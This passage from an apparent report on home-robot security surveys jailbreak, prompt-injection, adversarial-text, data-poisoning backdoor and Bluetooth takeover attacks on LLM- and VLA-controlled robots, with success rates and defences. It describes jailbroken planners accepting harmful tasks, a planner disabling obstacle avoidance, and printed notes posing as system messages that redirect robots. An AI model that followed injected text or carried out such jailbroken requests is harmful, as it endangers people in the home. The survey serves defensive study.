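This obstacle protects people only while robots are limited. An attacker can use every skill that a company adds, and a robot that works better in unfamiliar homes will also be better at carrying out harmful tasks there. The newest planners can also make fewer kinds of mistakes that stop a plan. For example, a planner that passes plain-language instructions to a VLA has no fixed list of functions, so it can't call one that doesn't exist.

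### RoboPAIR on three machines

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Pennsylvania, presents the best-known demonstration. It adapts a chatbot attack called PAIR into RoboPAIR, which automatically searches for a request that gets past the model's refusals and favours answers that the robot could execute.

They tested it on three systems, with different levels of access:

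- Dolphins is a self-driving model from NVIDIA. Its weights are public, so the researchers had full access. They gave it short driving videos and counted a dangerous driving plan as a success. No car moved.
- The Jackal is a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, to which the researchers connected a GPT-4o planner. They knew the planner's instructions and the system's design, but the planner couldn't bypass the robot's ordinary control software.
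- The Go2 is a robot dog that Unitree has sold since July 2023, with GPT-3.5 behind its voice interface. The researchers could only give it spoken requests, as any customer could, and an attempt succeeded only if the dog physically did what they asked.

The tests covered seven harmful tasks per system, with five attempts at each. The Dolphins tasks included driving into pedestrians and off a bridge. The Jackal and the Go2 shared a list that included colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden area and secretly watching people. Two human experts checked the results.

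| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| PAIR, the original chatbot attack | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| Fixed template written by hand | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| Request without the incriminating context | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The models did refuse plain requests. All five successes on Dolphins came from a single task, ignoring a stop sign. PAIR did badly because it often produced stories or called functions that the robot didn't have.

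RoboPAIR's perfect score attracted the most attention, but the result in the row above it is more worrying. Requests that simply left out why the movement was harmful worked almost every time, without any automated search. Robey and colleagues themselves ask whether algorithms like theirs are necessary, and call robots of this kind "fundamentally unaligned". That is a strong phrase for systems that refused most plain requests, but it is fair because the refusals were so easy to get around.

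The method may sometimes fail, even though it succeeded in all 35 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a method with a true success rate of 92% would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. But five attempts at the same task are probably not independent. Counting each of the seven tasks as a single attempt lowers the 92% to 65%, which would still be an alarming success rate.

The Go2 also had a design fault, because its language-model planner could switch off the robot dog's obstacle avoidance. The researchers got the planner to do this, after which the dog would walk into whatever was in its way. Better refusal training wouldn't have fixed the fault, but Unitree could fix it by removing the model's access to that control.

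The jailbroken Jackal's planner sometimes went further than the request. When the researchers asked it to look for weapons, it suggested ways to hurt people with ordinary furniture, so the attacker in this case didn't need to think of every detail.

Before publishing, Robey and colleagues sent their findings and a draft of the paper to leading AI companies and to NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree. They thanked representatives of all three robot makers for discussing the work with them. They argued that the immediate danger was limited, because the robots couldn't carry out harmful actions without targeted requests in particular situations, and because attacking the Jackal or the Go2 required physical access.

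These results are dated, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old. None of the three machines was a home humanoid. Their tasks involved driving, walking, watching and getting in the way, whereas a home humanoid can also use its hands, for example to open a medicine cabinet.

### How well 2026 models resist

Recent models are good at refusing plain harmful requests. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contains 590 images of places where a robot or self-driving car might work, each paired with one harmful and one harmless request. The five models tested refused between 88% and 98% of the harmful requests and accepted between 95% and 99% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the most, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, the only one of the five built for robots, refused the least.

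Yeke and colleagues then attacked the Gemini model with RoboPAIR and the three methods from Zhang and colleagues. The last column below combines the six sets of images.

| Attack | Lowest success rate in any set | Highest | All 590 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild-sounding request with a harmful result | 29% | 99% | 75% |
| RoboPAIR | 17% | 81% | 56% |
| False context | 1% | 47% | 22% |
| Exploiting the gap between words and actions | 1% | 30% | 9% |

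Without an attack, the model accepted about 12% of the harmful requests. RoboPAIR raised that to more than half, and the mild-sounding requests raised it to three quarters. False contexts worked in about one case in five, whereas they had worked on GPT-4 Turbo most of the time in 2024. The two tests used different requests, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it fits the earlier pattern that developers have made the most progress against tricks also used on chatbots.

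The 9% in the last row comes from a benchmark that allowed the model only two answers, "okay" and "deny". The model produced no separate list of steps, so it couldn't refuse in words while obeying in action, and the 9% isn't evidence that models have stopped doing this. No robot moved, so the results also don't show how many of the accepted requests would have led to a plan that worked.

The 75% may also be too high because a language model rewrote the requests to sound mild, and rewriting can remove the harm along with the alarming words. If "smash the bottle" becomes "move the bottle to the counter", "okay" is the right answer. A test that also checked the resulting movement would show whether the planner had accepted a harmful request or a harmless one.

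The choice of model makes a large difference. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an experiment in which one robot system proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often with one language model as with another. Google replaced ER 1.6 with ER 2 in July 2026, and stronger general models are also available. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the harmful goals in Cui and colleagues' test sequences, but those sequences contained no jailbreaks. Yeke and colleagues did not attack ER 2 or Opus 5.5, so their results describe a robot planner one generation behind the best.

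Nobody appears to have published a jailbreak test on a home humanoid. Yeke and colleagues list humanoids as future work. Lu and colleagues say they tried their attack on humanoid robots as well as arms, but their headline rates also include simulations, and they built their harmful tasks around a single type of robot arm. Neither paper measures how often attempts to jailbreak NEO or Figure 03 would succeed. The makers may have run such tests privately. Until one of them publishes the results, it is sensible to assume that a determined person can jailbreak the planner, though how much time and effort that would take is unknown.

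### Why a robot jailbreak could be worse than a chatbot jailbreak

A chatbot jailbreak causes harm only if someone acts on the text, so a simple model of the chance that one attempt ends in harm is

P(harm) = P(model complies) × P(someone acts on the text) × P(they succeed)

For a robot, the formula is shorter:

P(harm) = P(planner complies) × P(robot completes the plan)

Suppose the chatbot and the robot's model each comply with half of jailbreak attempts, one in ten people who jailbreak the chatbot act on its answer, and half of those succeed. Harm then follows 2.5% of chatbot attempts. If the robot completes harmful plans as often as Figure's robot completed chores in unfamiliar houses, which was 56% of the time, harm follows 28% of robot attempts. The chatbot figures are invented, and harmful plans may be harder or easier than household chores. Still, harm from the robot doesn't require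 a second person to be willing to act, or the same person to make a second decision. It depends instead on the robot's competence, which companies are spending billions to improve.

This argument also applies to purely digital AI, since a language model with access to someone's email or bank account can act without waiting for a person. Ma and colleagues treat irreversible physical consequences as the main difference between robots and these systems. A scald can't be reversed the way a bank payment sometimes can. The difference is one of degree, since leaked photographs can't be recalled either. Robots also leave less time to intervene, because a tipped pan empties in a second or two, while someone reading a chatbot's answer can reconsider before acting on it.

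A working jailbreak can also spread as a sentence or a recording, so the person who finds it doesn't have to visit each home where it is used. Robey and colleagues developed their requests on language models, without the robot dog, and the requests worked when later spoken to it. Lu and colleagues also found that attacks developed on one model could work on others. If 10,000 households had the same robot, one household in 500 tried a method found online, and it worked half the time, there would be ten successful jailbreaks.

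Copying also helps the defender, because a manufacturer that learns of a jailbreak can send a fix to every connected robot overnight. But it has to learn of the jailbreak first, which may be difficult because people speak to home robots in private. Houses also differ, so a request that leads to an injury in one may fail in another because a closed door stops the robot. Of the three arguments, the strongest seems to be that no person stands between the model's output and the harm, because this argument applies to every robot and doesn't depend on how quickly a jailbreak spreads.

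### A malicious person could do it without the robot

A man who wants to hurt his brother and is standing in the same kitchen has hands, and there are knives in the drawer. He doesn't need to spend an evening persuading a robot that drops things. What matters is the harm that the robot adds:

added risk = P(harm with the robot in the house) − P(harm without it)

Jailbreaking a home robot adds almost no risk when the attacker is a strong adult who is already in the room and doesn't mind being identified, because he could do the harm himself. It may even lower the risk if he wastes time on the robot. This is a good reason not to judge home robots by the most lurid demonstrations. For example, one of RoboPAIR's seven tasks is placing a bomb, which only works if the attacker already has one.

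Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about their own attacks, which they say would require physical access to the robot, no basic safety monitoring and a dangerous object already within its reach. Those conditions are a real barrier in a laboratory, but in a family kitchen people have access to the robot and dangerous objects are within its reach every day. The objection is also much weaker for people who lack something the robot can provide.

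The attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access, but a product that takes instructions over the internet removes that requirement. A former partner whose phone still works with the robot's app may live in another city. That person could already send threatening messages, but the robot may let them act physically inside the house. The comparison with a knife in the drawer doesn't apply here, because the robot gives the attacker an ability they did not have before.

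Using a robot can make an attack easier to deny. Someone who gets a robot to leave a bucket on the top step can blame the machine, and doesn't have to explain being at the stairs, as someone who pushed the victim would. The excuse will be more believable if robots often leave things in stupid places by themselves. A log of requests would help investigators, but the jailbreaks that worked best in Yeke and colleagues' tests were the ones that sounded ordinary, so the log might contain only a request to take the bucket upstairs. Investigators would also need to know what the person who made the request could see, and whether they knew the victim was about to come down.

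An abusive partner who lives in the house can already use violence, and a robot adds little to that. It adds more to surveillance and control, which take constant attention that the abuser can't give while at work or asleep. The relevant test results are therefore those for spying rather than violence. The Go2 obeyed two of five plain requests to watch people covertly, and every jailbreak method that Robey and colleagues tried on that task worked all five times. GPT-4o went along with only 2% of Zhang and colleagues' plain requests to violate someone's privacy, but with 39% when they supplied a false context.

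The abuser may also be the registered owner, and so may not need a jailbreak. A robot should normally obey a request to keep the front door locked or put a phone on a high shelf. Refusal training can't establish whether the person asking has the right to decide for everyone else in the house. A maker could let any adult in the home stop the robot, see what it has recorded and find out who gave it an order. These controls would help the victim more than training the planner to recognise more suspicious phrases.

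Parents rely on the fact that a six-year-old can't lift a full kettle or reach the bleach on the top shelf, but the robot can do both. A child can also get past a refusal without malice. Many jailbreaks work by supplying a false context, and children often invent them when they play. A child who pretends that the kitchen is a pirate ship and the robot is the cook may stumble on a jailbreak without knowing that the robot was supposed to refuse. Older children may learn a method at school and try it for fun.

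A child can jailbreak the planner during play without meaning any harm, so the risk exists even when a manufacturer's customers are not criminals. Manufacturers need to test the planner with the requests that children make while playing, including those made after the robot has refused three times.

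## When the model outputs movement directly

The planners in those tests could decline in words, but a VLA outputs movements, so the closest it can come to a refusal is to keep still or back away. If its developer never trained it to do that when a request is harmful, a person can simply ask for the harmful action, without a jailbreak.

### Learning to imitate without learning to decline

The imitation training that most VLAs receive minimises a loss, which the survey by Li and colleagues gives, slightly simplified here, as

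loss = −E [ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l) ]

where aₜ is the demonstrator's action at step t, o₁…oₜ is what the robot had observed by then, l is the instruction and E is the average over all recorded demonstrations. Since the loss has no term for declining, a VLA can learn to hold back only from recordings in which the demonstrator held back. These are rare. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, point out that standard datasets consist mainly of successfully completed tasks, and that recording refusals with a human operator is expensive and can itself be dangerous.

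The researchers measured the effect with pairs of tasks that need the same movements, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained four VLAs on ten safe tasks only. As the models improved at those tasks, they also improved at the hazardous counterparts. By the end of training, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones in simulation. It reached the point where harm was imminent in 61% of the hazardous runs, so counting only completed harm would have made failures of skill look like caution.

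On a real robot arm, π0 completed 46% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed 89% of the safe tasks and 82% of the hazardous ones.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested a version of π0.5 that outputs only movements. They gave it five tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on a stove, and changed only whether the reason given for each task was harmless or harmful. The model succeeded in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and 95.4% of runs with an openly harmful one.

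A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the bare task 19 times out of 20 but completed none of the 560 runs that included a reason, harmful or harmless. The extra sentence itself caused the failures. A tester who tried only the harmful requests would have given the model a perfect safety score.

In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen robot models, including NVIDIA's GR00T N1 for humanoids, on 1,200 generated scenes with hazardous instructions. Ten of the models output movement every time, and OpenVLA, which had the lowest rate, did so 95.67% of the time. However, the test counted almost any movement as unsafe, so a robot that moved a knife away from someone's hand would also have failed. The result therefore shows that these models hardly ever respond to danger by keeping still, but not how often they would have hurt someone.

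### Why a language model's refusals may not survive

Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model, which may already have had refusal training. But a model that refuses in sentences may not refuse in other kinds of output. For example, it might refuse to tell a child where the lighter is but still draw a box around it on an image. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, compared 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair asked for an answer in words, and the other asked for a point or a box on the image. Five vision-language models refused the second kind 31 to 59 percentage points less often, depending on the type of harm, and safety instructions in the prompt didn't close the gap.

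Training on robot data may then weaken the refusals further. It changes the weights that produced them, and the imitation loss has no term for preserving them. Karne and Balaji looked for signs of this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the original language and vision-language models, the probe scored almost 1. Robot training lowered the score by the following amounts:

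| Model after robot training | Harm implied | Harm stated as fact | Harm announced outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| π0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Karne and Balaji did not count refusals before and after training, so the loss of refusals is inferred from a weaker harm signal. That signal is hard to interpret, because a classifier that only checked which words appeared scored at least 0.97. The information may also survive in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Both VLAs had extra training on this set of simulated tasks, which may explain some of the drop. Training can't remove refusals if the developer starts from a language model that never had refusal training.

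### Text that can produce any movement

A plain request gets a VLA to do something it has learned to do, but adversarial text can go further and make it output a movement the attacker has chosen. The attacker uses the model's weights to search for this text, which need not make sense to a person. This kind of attack exploits the numerical link between text and movement, whereas RoboPAIR searched for requests that would get past a planner's refusals.

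Jones and colleagues applied such attacks to VLAs in 2025. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the attacks could reach the full action space of commonly used VLAs, and the effect often persisted over longer periods. For a typical arm, OpenVLA outputs seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Each can take 256 values, which gives 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible actions. An attacker with full reach can obtain any of them, including ones that no sensible instruction would produce. Persistence matters because a single action moves the arm only slightly, and hitting someone takes many actions in a row.

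*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) re-tested the attack in simulation on three VLAs, counting it as successful if the arm stayed frozen throughout the trial.

| Model | Trials in which the arm froze |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 79% |
| SpatialVLA | 7% |
| π0-fast | 0% |

They attribute the differences to how each model encodes actions, with OpenVLA's simple scheme the easiest to attack. The re-test doesn't refute the finding of full reach, because an attacker who can't freeze a model might still be able to steer it. But it shows that results on one VLA don't reliably predict results on another. Most published work on attacks and defences mainly tests OpenVLA, so the literature may make newer designs look more vulnerable than they are.

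A frozen arm counts as a successful attack here but as the safe response in *RoboShackles*. Either judgment can be right for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on someone.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also teach the model to respond to a trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues corrupted 4% of the demonstrations so that a certain object and phrase, appearing together, would set off a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. On a real robot arm, π0-fast carried out the whole sequence in 50% of trials with the trigger, and completed its normal task in 60% of trials without it. A company that collects demonstrations from thousands of strangers therefore has to check them for tampering as well as quality.

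### SafeVLA and the cost of unsafe movement

Developers can also change what the model learns to optimise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They added limits on unsafe behaviour:

maximise E [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

subject to E [ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ,ₜ ] ≤ bᵢ for every i

Here rₜ is the reward at step t for doing the requested task. The cost cᵢ,ₜ is 1 if a violation of type i occurs at that step and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. E is the average over the robot's attempts, and bᵢ is the budget for violations of type i. The violations include getting stuck in corners, hitting things that have gone out of view, damaging fragile objects, knocking things off edges and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

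To train the model, they turn the limits into prices. In its standard form, the problem becomes

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −J(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ (Cᵢ(θ) − bᵢ) ]

where θ is the model's weights, J is the expected reward and Cᵢ is the expected cost of violation i. The multiplier λᵢ works as a price. It rises while the robot exceeds its budget, which makes violations more expensive, and falls when the robot is within it. This adjustable price worked better than any fixed penalty they tried that met the same limit.

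Zhang and colleagues compare their method with FLaRe, which trains a similar model for task success alone. They set the limit on safety violations at 20% of FLaRe's level.

| Simulated task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

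SafeVLA reduced total cost, a measure of safety violations, by 83.58% and raised success by about three percentage points on average. On tasks that were practically impossible, its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things without making progress. In a small real-world test, a two-armed robot picked up an object while avoiding obstacles, and the results matched the simulation.

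This is a large improvement, but a robot that commits eight violations every time it fetches something is not ready for home use. The limits also apply to averages, so a model can meet them and still have an occasional very unsafe run. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of training for treating safety as a soft objective, and proposes a layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot is operating.

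Later methods change how the model learns about danger. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates from camera images which situations the robot can still safely get out of. The model pursues the task when the robot is well within this safe range and learns to recover when it is near the edge. Compared with SafeVLA across five benchmarks, this cut safety cost, a measure of unsafe behavior, by 57% on average and raised success by 13 percentage points. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the VLA inside a learned video model that predicts collisions, so the robot can make mistakes in simulation.

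SafeVLA's safety costs don't account for who made a request or why. A robot that carried bleach to a toddler without touching the furniture would have a safety cost of zero.

### Teaching a VLA to refuse and to stop

Refusal demonstrations address the meaning of a request more directly. Chen and colleagues generated recordings in which the robot starts a hazardous task, approaches the object, and returns to a safe position before causing harm. They mixed these in equal proportion with ordinary demonstrations. On the real arm, π0's completion of hazardous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4% (two of 500 trials), while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same.

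That is the most encouraging result for VLAs so far. In simulation, though, the remaining failures clustered in pairs that look alike, such as handing different things to a baby, which suggests that the model had partly learned surface cues. Yin and colleagues trained one of their thirteen models to keep still in hazardous scenes, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. Its success on one set of ordinary tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1%. Once a VLA has learned to refuse, an attacker can try to jailbreak it, but neither experiment included anyone trying to.

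A robot may also have to stop halfway through a task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary VLA begin a forbidden task in simulation, then handed control to versions trained not to do it. Some versions never turned on a stove when they began from the starting position, but did so almost every time when they took over partway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

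Liu and colleagues then trained the model to hold still at every stage of the forbidden task, while continuing to practise the permitted ones. After a takeover, the completion rate for the forbidden task fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded drops. Success on permitted tasks remained at 96.9% and 93.1% in the two sets of tasks they report in detail. The method handles one forbidden task at a time, and is suitable only where holding still is safe, which it would not be for a robot pressing a pillow against someone's face.

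### What carries over to Helix 02

Nobody appears to have published a test of Helix 02 with harmful requests or adversarial text. It differs from most of the models above because its language layer passes numbers to a motor network. GR00T N1 is probably the most similar of them, because it also has a vision-language module that feeds a separate movement module.

| Finding | What researchers have shown | What it suggests about Helix 02 |
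|---|---|---|
| VLAs carry out harmful requests | Several VLAs in simulation, and π0 on a real arm | Likely to apply, unless Figure has trained refusals or checks requests first |
| Robot training weakens the harm signal | Two VLAs, measured with probes | Plausible, because movement errors also adjusted the language layer in the original Helix |
| Adversarial text can produce any action | Common VLAs, with very uneven results in a re-test | Unknown |
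| Refusal demonstrations reduce harm | Two VLAs in simulation, one of them also on a real arm | Worth trying, but no evidence yet for whole-body movement |

The third row is the most uncertain. An attacker would need the weights of Helix 02 or a good substitute, and the attack text would have to affect the robot's movement through the language layer and two further networks. System 0 learned from human movement, which may rule out some bizarre motions but wouldn't necessarily rule out pushing someone, since people do that too. None of these obstacles was designed as a safeguard.

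A language layer could still refuse a task before the motor network starts. Chen and colleagues tested a partial equivalent by placing a separate vision-language model above a VLA and letting it hold the arm still. It caught an average of 77% of hazardous tasks across seven categories, including every electrical and fire hazard but none of the threats to property. That model output an explicit verdict, whereas Helix 02's language layer outputs only a vector, so a refusal would have to be encoded as numbers that make the motor network stop.

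When a model outputs movement directly, a tester can't read a refusal and has to infer it from what the robot does. Paired tasks make this possible. If the robot reliably hands over a toy but never a knife of the same size and weight, something in the system is probably refusing. If it drops both, the tester can conclude only that the robot is clumsy.

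## Other ways in: voices, signs, networks and remote operators

A home humanoid takes in words from televisions and parcel labels as well as from people, and anyone who breaks into its software can move it without words. The table lists the main ways to influence the robot and a control that would block misuse of each.

| Who or what | Access it gives | Control that would stop misuse |
|---|---|---|
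| Owner | Every ability and setting | Protections for other people in the house that the owner can't switch off |
| Child | Spoken requests | A short list of things children may ask for |
| Guest | Spoken requests, and often the Wi-Fi password | A guest permission level that expires, and a separate network for the robot |
| Television | Speech with no speaker in the room | A check on where the sound comes from |
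| Note on the fridge | Text in the planner's input | A rule that text in the room can inform a task but never start one |
| Parcel label | The same, for a stranger who never enters the house | The same rule, plus the owner's confirmation for risky steps |
| Phone app | Chores, monitoring and remote control from anywhere | A second login step, and an easy way to remove old phones |
| Maker's servers | Potentially every connected robot at once | Limits that the robot enforces itself, whatever the server sends |
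| Remote operator | Live video and control of the body | Approval for each session, and a stop button in the house |
| Software update | Lasting changes to anything that software controls | A digital signature that the robot checks before installing |

Refusal training helps when a person asks for something harmful. It doesn't settle whether a television is entitled to ask for anything.

### Instructions in the room

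A planner receives its developer's rules, the owner's request and the camera image as one combined input, so a note visible in the image can affect the plan much as a typed request can. Ma and colleagues attribute prompt injection to this lack of strict isolation between safety rules and input from users or surroundings. Training can teach a model to give the developer's rules more weight, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

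The robot can't ignore all writing, because much of the writing in a house is useful. Grammar is a poor guide to which words matter. "Do not touch" beside wet paint is phrased as a command, but it is useful as a warning that the paint is wet. "Take two tablets with food" is also a command, but it is addressed to the patient. People interpret such text by working out who wrote it and for whom, which an image may not show.

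*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) demonstrates two kinds of mistake on a small robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. When someone asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, it did so despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In another demonstration, a few words in a nearby artwork made the model raise a false safety alert and refuse a legitimate request. The paper's filter handled both cases correctly, but two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

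Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) provide much better numbers in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a robot's worktable with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan where a piece of fruit should go. Each photograph included one of 21 printed notes. One was a friendly greeting, and the other 20 were meant to change the robot's choice of object or basket. They tested each note ten times with every combination of model, three table layouts and three wordings of the request, for a total of 5,670 trials.

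The greeting never caused an attacker's result. For the other notes, the success rate splits into two parts:

P(attack succeeds) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

| Model | Mentioned the note | Complied after mentioning it | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

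The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. A log of those explanations would therefore help an investigator, but the robot may have finished the task before anyone reads it.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that posed as a message from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the request was worded, but at most 13% of the time on Qwen. One safety-themed note worked in every trial under several conditions. This is a problem because real safety notices are the written messages a household robot most needs to follow.

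Giving the robot more detailed instructions made it more vulnerable. When the request spelled out the sorting rule, the success rate of notes that rewrote the rule rose from zero to 38% on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three simple defences. Telling the model to ignore printed instructions cut the attack success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Gemini. Asking the same model in a separate call whether the plan matched the request cut it to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini. Both defences cut the rate to zero on Qwen. Covering all text in the image before the planner received it stopped every attack on all three models, but it would also prevent a robot from reading a medicine label.

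No robot arm moved in these trials, and the mistake they tested, putting fruit in the wrong basket, was harmless. The notes were ordinary sentences, and an attacker who used software to optimise the wording might do better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old, but better reasoning in newer models may not solve the problem. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models on malicious text of the kind a wearable camera might pick up, and found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make them more resistant. Attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give guidance, which is most of a planner's job.

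Other tests may overstate the danger. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) gave the text of notices directly to the model, and describes its success rates as upper bounds because a real camera misreads some writing. An attack written on a crumpled label across a hall, for example, will often fail.

A note can also contain a harmful request, which combines injection with a jailbreak. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) argues that robot models treat instructions written on a wall as legitimate commands, so an attacker can make a robot do something dangerous without speaking to it.

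Attackers can exploit sound in similar ways. Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions embedded in images and audio got past defences that checked only text. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 used only speech to make a Unitree Go2 robot dog attack a person. In a living room, the speech might come from a video that a teenager is playing, and whoever recorded it might be targeting thousands of robots.

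### Speaker recognition and permission levels

Jang and colleagues say in their announcement that NEO can recognise when someone is addressing it, but they don't mention whether it can identify the speaker. A robot that can't identify speakers has to give everyone who talks to it the same permissions.

Speaker recognition usually starts with each member of the household saying a few sentences. A neural network turns the recordings into a vector that represents the voice. When someone speaks later, the network produces a new vector, and the software accepts the person as the owner if

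cos(e, e_owner) = (e · e_owner) / (|e| × |e_owner|) ≥ τ

where e is the new vector, e_owner is the stored one and τ is a threshold. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Raising τ keeps out more strangers but also rejects the owner more often, for example when the owner has a cold.

Permission levels then determine what each person can ask for. A guest might be allowed to request a towel and a carer to request medicine, while only the owners could have the front door opened. An ordinary program can compare the speaker's level with each skill the planner calls, and rewording the request doesn't change the result. But if a robot passes only a latent vector between its networks, the program has no skill calls to check.

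The threshold τ offers little protection against recordings or cloned voices. A good recording contains the owner's real voice, so it can score almost as high as live speech. Cloning software imitates the voice features that the recogniser measures, and it needs only a sample, which most people have already posted online or left on a voicemail. Raising τ enough to block a good clone would probably lock out the owner too.

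Asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase defeats a simple recording, but not software that clones a voice live. Detectors can look for traces of a loudspeaker or synthetic speech, though they tend to do worse on cloning methods missing from their training data. The robot could also check whether the voice comes from a visible person whose mouth is moving. NEO has four beamforming microphones, according to 1X, and such microphones can estimate where a sound comes from. This check should rule out most televisions, but not a person mouthing along to a phone.

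The robot should therefore require something besides a voice command, such as a tap on the owner's phone or a code on a keypad, before it unlocks a door or fetches opioids. The extra step is a nuisance, but only a few requests need it. The step also has to work for people who can't easily use a phone, or the robot will exclude some of the owners who need it most.

Permission levels don't stop prompt injection either. Suppose the owner asks the robot to unpack a parcel, and a line on the label gets the planner to add "open the back door" to its list. The program looks up the owner's level, which permits opening doors, and allows the step. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. One remedy is to lower the permission level for the rest of a task once the robot has read text from an unknown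 source, so that opening a door needs fresh approval.

### Taking over a humanoid by Bluetooth

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as apparently the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The flaw affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs.

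The robots relied on built-in encryption keys that Makris had already made public, and they ran any code an attacker inserted into the Wi-Fi setup. Anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root access, or complete control of the robot's computer. A compromised robot could then take over others nearby without human help.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. After they published, Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists H1 firmware up to version 1.4.4 and Go2 and B2 firmware up to 1.1.8 as affected. It is unclear whether later versions fix the vulnerability completely.

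In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new way to take over the G1 from Bluetooth range. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that only Unitree's cloud service could unlock the robot's security key, but the service did this for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme used the key and further flaws in the robot's own software to gain root access.

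Unitree handled this report much better. It added an ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The check stops a stranger from using the cloud service to unlock someone else's robot. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the underlying Bluetooth flaws remained when Laflamme published, and that no firmware version was confirmed to fix them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists versions up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable. A round-up published on 4 December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), rates the practical risk to most British households as small, which is fair while so few of them own a humanoid.

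An intruder with this access needs no jailbreak, because they can send motor commands directly and bypass the planner's refusals, the permission levels and any check on the written plan. Laflamme warns that an attacker could also switch off the G1's collision detection. Speed limits and barrier functions that run on the compromised computer would be no more reliable. A soft body, weak motors and a stop circuit with its own controller would still work, so they matter more for a robot with a network connection.

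Laflamme tested the spread between only two robots, in one room. How far it would go depends on how many robots are within range of each other. If one home in 1,000 had a G1 and Bluetooth reached ten neighbouring homes, a compromised robot would have 0.01 others in range on average, and the infection would almost always stop there. Home humanoids would have to become very common before a Bluetooth worm could spread across a suburb. In a warehouse with 20 robots in range, the worm could reach all of them.

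### Servers, apps and updates

Attacks through the maker's own systems have no such range limit. Feng and colleagues put cloud services, updates and fleet data in a layer of their own, and stress that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. Unitree again provides most of the examples:

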